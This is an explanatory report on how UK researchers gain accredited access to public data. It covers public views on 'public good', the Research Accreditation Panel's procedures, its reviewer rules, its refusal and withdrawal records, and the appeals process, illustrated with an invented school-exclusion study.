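5. Every organisation should apply safeguards such as the Five Safes. With these in place, participants wanted more use of public data, and many considered it harmful to leave useful data in storage.

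In June, many participants thought that research should help as many people as possible, while others would have put the greatest need first, even if few people had it. Agreement that need matters more than numbers came only in the July session, from at most ten people. A few participants wanted to limit the benefits to the people whose data the researchers were studying. Some expected private companies to be more efficient than public bodies, while others strongly opposed their involvement.

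The participants also distinguished "public interest" from "public good", which the criteria do not. They often took "public interest" to mean something that interests the public, whether or not it is good, but understood "public good" as something wholly good. By that standard, a project with a large benefit and a small harm might not qualify.

ADR UK has acted on some of this. *Walking the walk* (Kashef, 2025) describes new public panels in England and Northern Ireland, more frequent meetings of the existing panel in Wales, and work with young people who had been in care to present research about them. These measures involve the public in research and communication, which falls short of the role in access decisions that participants had asked for.

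### The Scottish workshops of 2025

Research Data Scotland, which helps researchers access public data in Scotland, looked more closely at how to judge individual projects. Its *New report published on public opinions of data access for research* (2025) describes three workshops, run with the market research company Ipsos in April and May 2025, for 32 people from across the country. In *Trust, transparency and the public good*, Oldfield (2025) reports that participants acted as reviewers of hypothetical projects outside health, some of which might not be approved in reality. They discussed which risks were too great, when benefits outweighed risks, and what precautions a project would need.

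They found it difficult to write a single definition of public good, but they agreed on some broad criteria, including tangible benefits, safeguards for vulnerable groups and priority for public wellbeing over financial interests. They accepted that research can serve the public good by filling a gap in knowledge, even if nothing tangible follows. Despite some scepticism, they also accepted access for private companies that meet the same public-good test. Research Data Scotland reports that they considered it essential to vet a company's structure, history and values before giving it access. The Scottish Government's *Enabling faster secure access to data by industry for public benefit* (2026) gives a practical reason to listen to such conditions, which is that a loss of public trust would set back research with public data.

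The workshops led to a change in who sees the public-good statement. Research Data Scotland's *Research for public good* asks applicants for a statement that a Public Impact Advisory Group reads before the approval panel does. The group advises but does not decide. *About the Public Impact Advisory Group (PIAG)* gives the dates of a pilot as October 2025 to March 2026. Members read the statement using Research Data Scotland's definition of public good, which differs from the Authority's. It defines public good as a "net good", a benefit that the associated risk does not outweigh. Research Data Scotland also prefers one or two well-evidenced benefits to a long list.

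### Where applicants and the public differ

All twelve Panel applicants in the OSR's sample claimed to provide evidence for public policy. The participants in 2022 complained about what happens once the evidence has been provided. One said that figures on how often the police stop Black people had not prevented the police from doing it. An applicant who publishes such figures has done what the statement promised, but this participant would not yet see the benefit.

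They also differ on harm. Participants wanted decision-makers to consider it before releasing any data, if necessary by consulting the people concerned, and to refuse data to projects that would widen inequality. Applicants must answer a question about adverse effects, but the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) coded only benefits, so its analysis does not show how seriously applicants take harm. The grounds do not put inequality first, and the OSR's *How statistics can serve the public good* (2024) takes a neutral position on which outcomes are in the public good.

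There is a stronger case for adopting the participants' view on harm than their view on inequality. If every project had to reduce inequality, an economist could not get data to check the official inflation figures, even though participants in the July session accepted that sort of work as a public good. Reviewers could ask every applicant about possible harm without excluding such a study.

Applicants may be needlessly cautious about claiming that checking existing research is a public good. Workshop participants valued such checks as a way to make statistics more truthful, yet few Panel applicants claimed this benefit. The comparison is rough because the applications predate the workshops and participants discussed hypothetical projects rather than real statements.

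### What a dialogue with 68 people can show

A group of this size is good at raising concerns that experts have missed. If 5% of the population had a particular worry, a random sample of 68 people would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. The participant who knew young people carrying knives pointed out a harm that an applicant might never have considered. Workshops also give people time to learn about a complicated subject and explain their reasons, which most surveys do not.

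A group like this cannot show how common a view is. Even if half of a random sample of 68 people held a view, the share of the population holding it could easily be anywhere from 38% to 62%. This sample was not random, and Harkness and colleagues state that it does not represent the UK public. Only 19 participants lived in England, where more than four-fifths of the UK's people live, and only one gave an age of 65 or over. People in a discussion also influence each other, so their answers are not 68 independent opinions.

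The two organisations that commissioned the work may also have influenced participants, since they provided much of what participants knew about the system. Staff from both stayed throughout the London workshop. At the later workshops they left after their presentations, in case people felt uncomfortable criticising them.

Some of the findings recur in other studies. The Scottish participants also wanted safeguards and a public role in approval. Ipsos' *National Data Library Report* (2026), based on ten focus groups and ten interviews in early 2025, found a strong wish to know who could use which data and why. This overlap makes it less likely that the 2022 results came from an unusual set of people. But all three studies are small and qualitative, and none can show how much delay or lost research the public would accept in return for a say in decisions.

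### Intention and benefit

Applicants write the public-good statement before they have analysed the data. Because the criteria concern a project's primary purpose, a good statement is relevant evidence. For example, a researcher who has already arranged to brief a council probably wants the council to use the results. But the form also requires applicants to demonstrate that the project "will deliver" a benefit, which nobody can do in advance.

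The zero-hours project will benefit councils only if the data show a clear pattern, a council hears about it, the council acts differently as a result, and the new approach works better than the old one. If each of these four steps had a 50% chance of following from the one before, councils would benefit one time in sixteen. A plan to brief councils makes them more likely to hear about the findings, but a better-written description of the benefits does not.

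Good writing is limited evidence even of an applicant's intentions. Applicants can copy the style of the Authority's published examples, and Research Data Scotland allows them to reuse text from their funding applications. The weak statement about zero-hours contracts could come from a researcher who has an excellent project but describes it poorly. Impact statements by AI researchers have the same weakness. Reviewers should therefore give more weight to details they can check, such as the date of a decision or a letter from a council that wants the results, than to general claims about impact.

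Evidence of actual benefit can come only after the application. The UK Statistics Authority asks researchers to report where they have published their results, which shows that the findings are available but not that anyone has used them. It also asks whether they would take part in a case study, but their answer does not affect accreditation. The Ministry of Justice decided to release new statistics on ethnicity in response to research on court records, which is evidence of a benefit that reviewers could not have seen in the application.

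## How an application is checked and decided

The UK Statistics Authority accredits most projects without asking the Research Accreditation Panel. Staff at the accredited processor check each application against a tool that the Panel has approved, and the Panel decides only the applications that need independent judgement. The current rules, from June 2026, are in the Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Terms of Reference* (2026).

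In an invented example, a university team applies to study whether pupils who narrowly avoid permanent exclusion from school offend less than excluded pupils. The team needs linked records from the data owners, the Department for Education and the Ministry of Justice.

### The draft and the standard form

The team first contacts the support staff of the processor where it plans to work, such as the Secure Research Service at the ONS. The researchers write the application, but the processor submits it.

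Researchers have often had to give the same information more than once. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 23 June 2025* (2025), a working group led by ADR UK was trying to cut this duplication. It produced a standard application form that any processor can use. The UK Statistics Authority recorded that when the Panel reviewed the form in September 2025, members wanted to limit the number of annexes and have the Authority monitor word counts, so that researchers would not feel they had to fill the space. One member asked whether the form needed as much detail about outside data containing only totals and averages, which carry little risk, as about outside data describing individuals. According to the Authority, the pilot was due to end in March 2026, with an evaluation at the Panel's workshop that month.

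### Agreement from the data owners

Both departments have to agree before the team can use their records. Under the 2026 terms, they should agree before the Panel considers the project, but in rare cases the Panel may accredit it subject to their later approval. The previous version, the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Terms of Reference* (membership as of September 2024), allowed no exception.

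Whether a data owner approves a project before or after accreditation can affect which data the project may use at first. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 15 May 2025* (2025) describe an extraordinary meeting about the project "Analysis to Incentivize Business Growth". The applicants wanted HMRC's payroll data, but HMRC had not yet approved the project. The Authority's head of legal services told the Panel that the code and criteria did not require prior approval, so its absence should not block accreditation. The Panel accredited the project as exploratory, with ONS data only, and agreed to meet again once HMRC had approved it.

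Members worried that applicants might use a decision by the Panel to put pressure on data owners, and a department would indeed find it harder to refuse a project that independent reviewers had already endorsed. But some pressure may be useful. If the Ministry of Justice disliked what a study might find, it would have to turn down a project that the Panel considered to be in the public good. If data owners decide first, two departments may spend weeks on an application that the Panel then finds inadequate. Panel members have suggested a single approval step shared with data owners, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 4 December 2024* (2024).

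### The Project Accreditation Tool

Once the draft is ready, the processor's staff check it against the Project Accreditation Tool. In June 2021, the Panel supported introducing the Tool so that "certain" projects could be accredited on its behalf, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minute Tuesday 8 June 2021* (2021). If the application complies, the Authority accredits the project. It periodically reports these decisions to the Panel, which can audit them.

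The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 9 September 2021* (2021) report that, after three months, researchers were waiting less and processors liked the Tool. By March 2024, most projects going through accreditation under the Digital Economy Act were taking this route. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 25 March 2024* (2024) suggest that this was because more data owners had come to accept it for projects using their data.

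The Panel has been less willing to delegate outside the Authority. In March 2025, Research Data Scotland proposed to apply the Act's conditions and the code's principles to projects that came through its own access service. According to the UK Statistics Authority, the Panel supported this as long as it kept the final decision on accreditation under the Act.

### What sends a project to the Panel

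Under the terms of reference, a project goes to the Panel when someone judges that it needs "independent advice and assurance". The terms do not define this need or specify who makes the judgement. Neither the terms nor the minutes recording the Tool's introduction and review list its categories. An applicant therefore cannot tell from these documents which route a project will take, and an outsider cannot tell whether difficult cases are being approved through the easier route. The Panel's audits are the main protection against such approvals.

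The minutes show two more specific triggers, one of which is the data owner's attitude. If more projects use the Tool because owners are content with it, an owner who is not can presumably have a project sent to the Panel.

The other is breadth. Some researchers want accreditation for a programme, a body of work whose questions develop over time. In the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 23 September 2024* (2024), the Panel asked to see any programme that tested the limits of accreditation. Members thought a very broad programme could make the research's public good harder to understand. Three months later, they considered a test case and found it too broad. They wanted a programme to start with specific questions under a broader one, explain the method for each question or set of questions, and report regularly on progress.

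Ed Humpherson of the Office for Statistics Regulation had raised the opposite concern in March 2024. He asked the Panel to consider approving "safe programmes" instead of "safe projects", because researchers often find that the data differ from what they expected and then have to redo an approved application. The Panel replied that researchers should still state their questions and starting point in advance, and later explain how the analysis had changed. This is a sensible compromise because it lets researchers adapt without letting them hide their original questions.

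The exclusion study has one clear question, so it would probably not need to go to the Panel for being too broad. But if the Ministry of Justice wants an independent review because the records concern young offenders, the Authority refers the project to the Panel.

### The Panel's five questions

The Authority's page on the Panel lists five questions for each project. For the exclusion study, they might work as follows:

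1. Is there public benefit? The findings could inform ministers' rules on exclusion, which is one of the six public-good grounds.
2. Is there demonstrable analytical merit? If the team compared excluded pupils with all other pupils, it would mostly find the differences that led to the exclusions. Pupils who narrowly avoided exclusion are a better comparison, because the two groups are more alike.
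3. Is the project feasible? The records must identify near-exclusions and contain enough of them, and the team must be able to finish the work.
4. Are any privacy implications sufficiently mitigated? A small town may have only two excluded pupils with convictions, so the team could publish results by region.
5. Has the project successfully completed a formal ethical review? The team's university would normally provide this.

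The Panel judges the public good of each project separately. In the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minute Tuesday 9 March 2021* (2021), members asked for the terms of reference to make clear that the Panel does not compare a project with other ongoing research. A second team with a similar study of exclusions would therefore not be at a disadvantage for applying later. The 2026 terms are more general and limit the Panel to the published accreditation criteria.

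This limit raises a question about merit and feasibility, because the UK Statistics Authority's list of criteria for applicants includes neither. They are relevant because the public benefit depends on them. A study cannot inform a decision if its method or data cannot produce the evidence needed.

Suppose the true rate of later offending is 20% among excluded pupils and 15% among pupils who narrowly avoid exclusion. The team would need about 900 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 150 in each group, the chance would be about 20%. The team would probably find no clear difference, and ministers might wrongly conclude that exclusion has no effect on offending. A study of this size would be unlikely to deliver the benefit described in the public-good statement, however important its subject.

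Researchers may not know how many pupils the records contain until they get access. The Panel discussed this in December 2025, when the Secure Research Service proposed to withdraw exploratory projects. Members agreed that whether a project is feasible often depends on the size of the dataset. They suggested that the service could give worried applicants a quick table of overall counts, which would reveal nothing about individuals.

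Reviewers have discretion in judging merit that they do not have under the six grounds. A member who disliked the exclusion study could criticise its method instead of its purpose, but outsiders can check that criticism. If a reviewer objects that 150 pupils are too few, for example, the team can calculate whether the sample is large enough and respond.

### How much data a project needs

A project may not request more data than it requires, so reviewers have to compare each item of data with the research question. The exclusion team needs the dates of a pupil's exclusion and any offence to tell which came first, but it does not need home addresses. Exact dates of birth might make the analysis slightly more precise than years of birth, but probably not enough to justify the greater risk that somebody recognises a pupil.

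This comparison works only if the research question is specific. For a project on "the causes of youth crime", almost any fact about a child could be relevant, so reviewers would have little basis for refusing any of the data requested. At the May 2025 meeting, members questioned the applicants about the datasets they proposed and how they would use the payroll data. The members also thought more research questions would have strengthened the application.

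Changes that make a project more feasible can also weaken privacy. Adding five more school years would give the exclusion team more pupils and make a real difference easier to detect. Adding more facts about each pupil might also improve the analysis, but it would make individual pupils easier to recognise, so reviewers should be more cautious about extra detail than about extra pupils.

In June 2025, after delays to several projects at the Secure Research Service, the Panel discussed how cautious to be about the risk of re-identification. Members wanted more thought given to what the Act means by "reasonably likely" and to whether the benefits outweigh the potential risks. They also wanted data owners to know that they could use their own judgement about the safeguards. The six grounds do not require weighing benefit against risk, but the Panel considers that balance when it discusses privacy.

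### What counts as ethical review

The fifth question is whether a formal ethical review has taken place, which is easier to establish than whether the review was thorough. In March 2024, the Authority's Centre for Applied Data Ethics raised this problem, having found that many institutions sort projects into tiers and treat the analysis of existing data as ethically harmless. They then approve such projects automatically, based on a little information from the researcher. The centre considers that this does not always meet the standard in the code and criteria.

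The exclusion study shows why the centre was concerned. The researchers would never meet a pupil, so a university might approve the study automatically. But the results could lead employers or teachers to treat excluded pupils as future criminals. A reviewer who considered only the risks to research participants would miss that risk.

The Panel agreed that ethics mattered but wanted an efficient process. It asked the centre for case studies of different reviews and a proposed policy. In 2021, the Panel had removed two categories from the Project Accreditation Tool because the ethical review already collected the same information. If that review is automatic, the shorter route may have a gap, with neither check properly examining what those categories covered.

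Another safeguard is the Authority's ethics self-assessment. The UK Statistics Authority (2022) described a form that combined it with the project application, so that researchers would not have to complete it separately. The Authority planned to test the form in one ONS service before offering it to other processors. The combined form also puts ethical questions in front of the people who decide on the project, although researchers still assess themselves.

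### Who sits on the Panel

The Panel must have an independent Chair, whom the National Statistician appoints, and at least six independent members who are senior researchers. The previous terms required four such members. The Panel must also include a senior representative of the National Statistician and at least three representatives of data providers in the UK government and the devolved administrations. The Authority's page lists seven independent members, including the Chair, and eleven people from government bodies, the devolved administrations and ADR UK.

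Members work under several rules:

- They sign an undertaking to keep applications confidential, and must decide free from personal or political influence.
- They declare outside interests that are relevant to the Panel's work. Where appropriate, they recuse themselves, meaning that they step aside, from decisions that could create a conflict of interest or appear to create one.
- The Authority takes both expertise and conflicts of interest into account when it assigns applications.
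- From March 2026, members serve for five years and may renew for three more. These limits do not apply to people who belong to the Panel because of their office.

The recusal rule would clearly apply to an independent member who worked in the same department as the exclusion team. It is less clear whether it applies to an HMRC official reviewing a request for HMRC data. The official is on the Panel because of that job, so the job may not count as an outside interest. At its May 2025 meeting, the Panel discussed a request for HMRC data and a separate programme from NHS England. Members from both organisations attended, and the minutes do not record whether any of them stepped aside.

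Such people are worth including because they know what the records contain and what could go wrong. But they should not be able to stop a project as reviewers when their own department can already refuse the data. The Authority could make this clearer by publishing any recusals with the minutes.

Recusal cannot resolve a conflict of interest in the organisation itself. The ONS is the Authority's executive office and runs the Secure Research Service, and in March 2024 most of the data in accredited projects still belonged to the ONS. The ONS may therefore own the data, host the research and employ the staff who check the application, and the independent members matter most in these cases.

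### Three reviewers or four

The Panel normally decides projects by correspondence. Members have five working days to reply with comments or a decision, and each may receive up to four applications a month.

The Authority's published documents appear inconsistent about how many members must reply. According to its undated guidance for applicants, three members consider each application, and at least one of them is independent. But under the terms of reference, a decision by correspondence requires written responses from at least four members, including an independent member. Every member assigned to a project must also explicitly approve it.

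The terms of reference are the Panel's own rules, so they should take precedence over general guidance. They set a quorum, the minimum number of members for a valid decision, of four and make no exception for projects. Read literally, they therefore require four responses for a project. But the two documents would be consistent if the quorum applied only to the Panel's collective business, such as approving a new form. Projects would then follow the separate rule about assigned members, and three responses could be enough. The Panel plausibly works this way in practice, but the Authority should correct the wording. The earlier terms had the same quorum, so the 2026 revision did not cause the mismatch.

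On either reading, a single assigned member can prevent approval by correspondence, and silence does not count as consent. The Panel can then discuss the project at a meeting. It did this in March 2021 with a COVID-19 infection study whose applicants wanted to add academic partners as the need arose. Members would not approve access for organisations they could not identify, so they accredited the project only for the people and purposes in the application.

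### What unanimity does

The unanimity rule could make approval much less likely for an unsound project and somewhat less likely for a sound one. Suppose, using invented rates, that each reviewer passes a sound project 95% of the time and an unsound one 30% of the time, and that the reviewers judge independently. All three would then pass a sound project 85.7% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) and an unsound one 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

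| Rule | Sound projects passed | Unsound projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 95% | 30% |
| Majority of three | 99.3% | 21.6% |
| All three | 85.7% | 2.7% |
| All four | 81.5% | 0.8% |

Now suppose the Panel receives 100 projects, of which 90 are sound. Compared with a single reviewer, three reviewers who must all agree would delay about eight more sound projects and stop about three more unsound ones. This could still be worthwhile, because the team behind a sound project can answer the objection and try again, but nobody can undo the harm from a bad study once it is public. Adding a fourth reviewer would delay about four more sound projects and stop, on average, only 0.2 more unsound ones.

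Real reviewers are not independent. They read the same application, so if the researchers leave out a serious problem, all three may miss it. They may also lack the same expertise. A 2025 review of members' skills suggested significant gaps in business and economics, although some members thought this might be due to how it grouped the subjects. If members can see each other's comments on the Panel's online platform, one confident reply may influence the rest.

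Suppose that half of the unsound projects have well-hidden flaws and each reviewer passes 55% of them, while the other half have obvious flaws and each reviewer passes only 5%. Each reviewer still passes 30% of unsound projects on average, but all three would now pass 8.3% of them, about three times as many as before. If reviewers always agreed, three would pass the same 30% as one.

The Authority can reduce this problem by choosing reviewers with different expertise. A statistician might notice that the exclusion study has too few pupils, while a criminologist might know that police forces record youth offences differently. Under a majority rule, two reviewers who missed such a flaw could outvote the one who noticed it. The unanimity rule prevents this, which is a better argument for it than the 2.7% figure.

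### How long it takes

When the Panel decided projects at meetings, a decision took six weeks on average. After it switched to correspondence by default, the average fell to eight working days, as the Authority reported in March 2021. Each member now has five working days to reply, but the reply may be a question to the applicants, so a decision may take longer than a week.

More recent figures are hard to find. The Authority presented end-of-year metrics to the Panel in December 2024 and December 2025, but the minutes of those meetings contain no numbers. In March 2024, it reported only that accreditations so far that year were at a similar level to 2023. The Panel asked for figures on the whole process from application to data access in December 2024, and for standardised delivery times from processors in March 2025. These would show how long researchers wait for data owners and for the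 data to be prepared, which a fast decision by the Panel does not shorten.

The Panel needed the Tool because, by a rough calculation, it would otherwise have been working close to its limit even if every member had always been available. Its 17 members other than the Chair could complete at most 68 reviews a month, enough for 22 projects with three reviewers each or 17 with four. The scheme had made nearly 1,300 accreditations by July 2026. If they began in October 2019, when the published list starts, the average is about 16 a month.

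If the Panel approves the exclusion study, the Authority publishes the accreditation on its website. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 28 June 2024* (2024) record the Panel's agreement that teams can use a shorter form to apply for up to three years beyond the initial five. Longer extensions are possible case by case. The team must justify the extra time and show that both departments' approvals are still current. If it has significantly changed its plans, it must submit a new full application.

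## Why projects are refused, sent back or withdrawn

The Research Accreditation Panel often sends applications back for changes, but outright refusals are hard to find. Its terms of reference from June 2026 commit the UK Statistics Authority to publishing summaries of rejected applications, with the reasons, as does an older version that the Authority issued with a membership list from December 2019. A search of the Authority's website found no such summaries. The minutes of 18 Panel meetings between February 2019 and December 2025 contain none either, and they record no clear refusal. The Panel also met at other times, so a refusal may be on record elsewhere.

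### The first 129 applications

From October 2019 to the end of 2020, the minutes gave the number of new applications at each meeting and the titles of those the Panel accredited. These figures cover every meeting in that period except February 2020:

| Meeting | New applications | Accredited at once |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 13 | 7 |
| November 2019 | 9 | 4 |
| December 2019 | 4 | 2 |
| January 2020 | 5 | 4 |
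| March 2020 | 8 | 6 |
| April 2020 | 12 | 11 |
| May 2020 | 20 | 16 |
| July 2020 | 9 | 7 |
| September 2020 | 14 | 8 |
| October 2020 | 13 | 10 |
| December 2020 | 22 | 16 |
| Total | 129 | 91 |

The Panel therefore accredited 71% of applications at the first attempt. The other 38 were not necessarily refused. By July 2020, 23 of the first 80 had not passed at the first attempt, but the Panel was "yet to completely reject" any application, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minute* (2020) for that month. The Panel attributed the lack of outright rejections to the help researchers receive with their applications.

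If a project needed only minor revisions, officials could accredit it once the researchers had made them. After major revisions, it went back to the Panel. Seven projects in the minutes came back this way, and the Panel accredited six. It accredited two of these on 12 December 2019, just over three weeks after asking for changes.

The Panel's pass rate rose from 50% in the last three months of 2019 (13 of 26) to 76% in 2020 (78 of 103). Applications may have improved, since the Panel asked for more support for applicants in November 2019 and praised the standard of applications in January and April 2020. The Panel may also have become more lenient. A change in the mix of projects is a less likely explanation, because the Panel stopped seeing some easy cases in 2020, which should have lowered its pass rate. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minute* (2019)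 for September, the Panel planned to review every application at first. From April 2020, officials could accredit projects that closely resembled earlier ones (UK Statistics Authority, *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes*, 2020). They had accredited 23 projects this way by December.

The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minute* (2021) for December 2020 records that the Panel moved its project decisions to an online platform and reduced its meetings to four a year. Later minutes deal mostly with policy and processors and name few projects.

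### Projects the Panel held back

The following projects had to wait, make changes or accept a condition:

| Date | Project | Outcome | Recorded reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Health and employment in Scotland | Conditional accreditation | Processor had no accreditation yet |
| November 2019 | Class in the creative industries | Accreditation after major revisions | None |
| November 2019 | A project without a published title | No accreditation yet, despite major revisions | None |
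| November 2019 to April 2020 | Three projects on linked tax, benefit and census records | Delay | Department for Work and Pensions had not approved them |
| December 2019 | Home ownership among young people; deaths among homeless people | Accreditation after major revisions | None |
| December 2019 | Concessionary fares in Northern Ireland | Conditional accreditation | Processor had no accreditation yet |
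| July 2020 | Local COVID-19 outbreaks | Accreditation subject to minor revisions | None |
| October 2020 | IT investment and productivity; wellbeing by occupation; early voting and study choices | Accreditation after major revisions | None |
| March 2021 | COVID-19 infection study | Accreditation without future partners | Panel could not identify the partners |
| December 2024 | Test case for a research programme | Request for more specific questions | Too broad |
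| May 2025 | Incentives for business growth | Exploratory accreditation only | HMRC had not approved it |

The recorded reasons concern data owners, processors and the breadth of the research, not public good. However, the minutes give no reason for any of the major revisions, so the Panel may have had doubts about public good in some of those cases. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minute* (2019) for October states that the data suppliers had approved all 13 projects, so a lack of supplier approval cannot explain why six did not pass.

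This does little to help applicants know what to avoid. The Authority could publish a one-line reason each time it requests major revisions, without naming the researchers.

### Reasons by criterion

The Panel also made general comments on applications, which show what it looked for.

The Panel's clearest complaint about public good dates from November 2019, when it accredited only four of nine new projects. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minute* (2019) for that meeting records that members found applications generally lacked detailed discussion of their wider public benefit, and wanted researchers to explain more clearly how they had considered and reduced ethical risks. The minutes do not connect either complaint to the five projects that did not pass. A project with a weak statement could still pass. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel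 Minutes* (2020) list 16 projects that passed at the first attempt in May 2020, and the zero-hours contracts project, whose statement had several gaps, appears to be among them.

A month after that complaint, the Panel discussed how some university applicants were using the Authority's ethics self-assessment tool, which is meant for researchers with no other source of ethical oversight. The Panel wanted them to go through their own university's ethical review first or justify not doing so, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minute* (2019) for December.

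The position on weak methods is less clear, but they can delay a project. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes March 2022* (2022), the Panel agreed that the code of practice does not require a review of methods before accreditation and that the Panel should concentrate less on them, though it still wanted research to be rigorous. Later that year, the UK Statistics Authority recorded that the application form had a new section on methodology and that the Panel had approved a new version of the Project Accreditation Tool to match. In 2025, members questioned the applicants for the business growth project about their method, among other subjects.

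The Panel decided in 2022 that an internal report meets the transparency requirement only if the researchers also make their findings openly available. A department that planned to circulate its results only among its own officials would therefore need an exemption. The Panel expected more requests for exemptions as more government projects joined the scheme, and asked for a policy on them.

None of the 18 sets of minutes shows the Panel holding back a project because it asked for too much data. Support staff may deal with this while researchers are still choosing their variables.

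Some apparent weaknesses do not count against a project. In the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minute* (2020) for September, the Panel considered some duplication useful because it allows researchers to validate results. In the Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minute* (2020) for October, the Panel confirmed that a project can also pass without a sponsor. Master's students face the same scrutiny as everyone else, because a researcher who is not yet fully accredited must work under one who is.

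### Projects that never reach a decision

A project can fail long before the Panel sees it. Support staff may tell the researchers that it does not qualify, or send them to another source of data. A data owner may refuse. The researchers may also run out of time or money, or lose interest.

In February 2019, the Panel said it would not consider projects whose data suppliers were unwilling to release the data, but it asked for a list of the projects' titles, the suppliers' names and their reasons (UK Statistics Authority, *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes*, 2019). This list would have shown whether departments were blocking projects that might embarrass them. The minutes of later meetings do not contain it.

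A data owner can also delay a project for months without refusing it. The three projects on linked tax, benefit and census records needed approval from three bodies. By January 2020, HMRC and the ONS's census team had agreed, but the Department for Work and Pensions had not, according to the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes* (2020). In April, the department was still working on the security controls that its Secretary of State required, and the researchers had been waiting since November.

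The Panel knew that its decisions gave an incomplete picture. In December 2019 it asked for figures on researchers' interest from first contact to submission, and in July 2020 it asked for the number of applications that ended before reaching the Panel.

A low refusal rate can make the test look lenient even when many drafts don't lead to accreditation. Suppose researchers draft 100 applications, drop 30 or take them elsewhere before submission, and the Panel refuses 2 of the remaining 70. The refusal rate is 2.9% (2 ÷ 70), but 32 of the 100 drafts have not led to accreditation.

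The Panel's 2.9% refusal rate doesn't show how strict the public-good test is, because that also depends on why the other 30 projects never reached the Panel. Suppose support staff told 15 of the research teams that their projects had no clear public benefit, data owners refused another 10, and 5 teams gave up because of delays. If the Panel's two refusals were also about public good, the test would have stopped 17 projects. If all 30 had instead dropped out because of data owners and delays, the test would have stopped at most two.

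The test can also improve projects without stopping them. Some of the 68 successful applications may have begun as vague drafts, and their researchers may have found a real user for their findings only because support staff insisted on one. An outsider would need to know how many projects left at each stage and why, and ideally how much the others changed, to judge how strict the test is.

Informal advice spares researchers a formal refusal and saves reviewers from reading hopeless applications. However, a support officer who misunderstands the six public-good grounds could turn away a good project without anyone else noticing. Processors could reduce this risk by recording a short reason whenever a project ends at this stage and letting the Panel check a sample.

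### The case for ending exploratory projects

In December 2025, the ONS made its case to the Panel for withdrawing exploratory projects from its Secure Research Service. Researchers are not allowed to publish the results of these projects. The UK Statistics Authority recorded that the Panel agreed the current system was inefficient and thought low demand suggested that exploratory projects were unnecessary.

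Besides the quick tables of overall counts, members discussed two alternatives. Researchers could apply for a full project with a caveat that they would first check whether it was viable. Or they could test their plans on synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones. For the invented study of school exclusions, the caveat would probably work better, because the team could look at the real records and stop if they contained too few pupils who had narrowly avoided exclusion. Synthetic records would help the team test its code, but they might not reflect how many such pupils the real records contain.

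Low demand is only weak evidence that researchers do not need exploratory access, because the ban on publication may deter them from applying. In February 2019, the Panel heard that most researchers who did exploratory work with the ONS later made a full application. In March 2022, it supported a suggestion to allow more exploratory work for researchers who cannot refine their plans until they know the quality of the data.

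The Panel had also used the category just seven months earlier, for the business growth project in the UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minutes* (2025) for May. Without the category, it would have had to make the researchers wait for HMRC or accredit an application it considered thin.

Some members asked in December whether any exploratory work would be left with no way to get data. The minutes record that the service would discuss the option's future with the Chair, but they record no final decision. If the ONS withdraws the option, researchers who then give up will not be counted as refusals.

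### Losing accreditation

A project can also lose its accreditation after it has started, for example because it is no longer in the public interest or has lost its ethical approval. Separate provisions apply to researchers and processors. In all three cases, the Panel receives a report on the problem and advises the Authority, which makes the decision. The terms of reference do not describe any suspension while the Authority investigates.

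None of the 18 sets of minutes records a withdrawal. This could mean that researchers keep to their plans, or that few people check whether they do. In March 2022, the Authority presented plans to check whether projects were staying within the scope of their accreditation. The Panel wanted the Authority to select some projects by risk and others at random, and warned that the work would need a lot of staff time.

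The random checks matter because checking only risky projects would not show how common breaches are overall. If the Authority checked 50 randomly chosen projects and found no breach, it could be 95% confident only that no more than about 6% of all projects were in breach.

Researchers can ask to change their plans. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel Minute* (2020) for March lists five kinds of change that they can request in the ONS's environments: researchers, timescale, variables, datasets and scope. If the team studying school exclusions also wanted to look at exam results, it could ask to widen its scope.

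Processors can face a one-off review outside the normal cycle. The UK Statistics Authority told the Panel in June 2024 that no incident had prompted this policy. It wanted a documented procedure in case a processor appealed or took legal action. Members asked for the policy to make clear whether a processor could lose its accreditation after a review. If it did, every project in its environment would have to stop or move, however much good the project was doing.

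### What an appeal can change

The Panel's minutes first mention appeals in February 2019, when someone suggested that researchers should be able to challenge the Panel's decisions. The Panel agreed a process that October. Under the current terms, applicants have 28 working days to appeal. They must provide evidence that the Panel did not follow its standard procedures, or that there was some other "material irregularity" in the assessment.

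An appeal therefore cannot succeed merely because the Panel misjudged a project's public good. If the Panel refused the exclusion study because members doubted that ministers would use the findings, the researchers could not appeal on the ground that they had strong evidence ministers would. They would have a better case if they discovered that a reviewer was running a rival study and had not declared it.

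Refusing a project because its methods are weak would be a borderline case. The applicant could argue that the Panel had broken its own rules by going beyond the published criteria. The Authority could reply that analytical merit is one of the Panel's five questions.

If an appeal meets the conditions, the National Statistician convenes an Appeals Panel of three:

- the Chair of the Research Accreditation Panel
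- an independent member of that Panel, if possible one who took no part in the original judgement
- the chair of the National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee.

The three people hearing the appeal may add an expert on the subject, and any of them can send a delegate. Two of the three come from the body whose decision is under appeal. This is less of a problem when the Panel decided by correspondence, because the Chair does not normally review those applications. If the Panel decided at a meeting, the Chair should send a delegate from outside the Panel.

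The Appeals Panel meets within 15 working days of the deadline for appeals, and the applicant hears the result within 15 working days of the panel's decision, which is final. If the panel decides at that meeting, the process can take up to 58 working days from the original refusal (28 + 15 + 15), or nearly twelve weeks. An applicant who can fix the problem will usually do better to revise the project, as the two teams did in December 2019.

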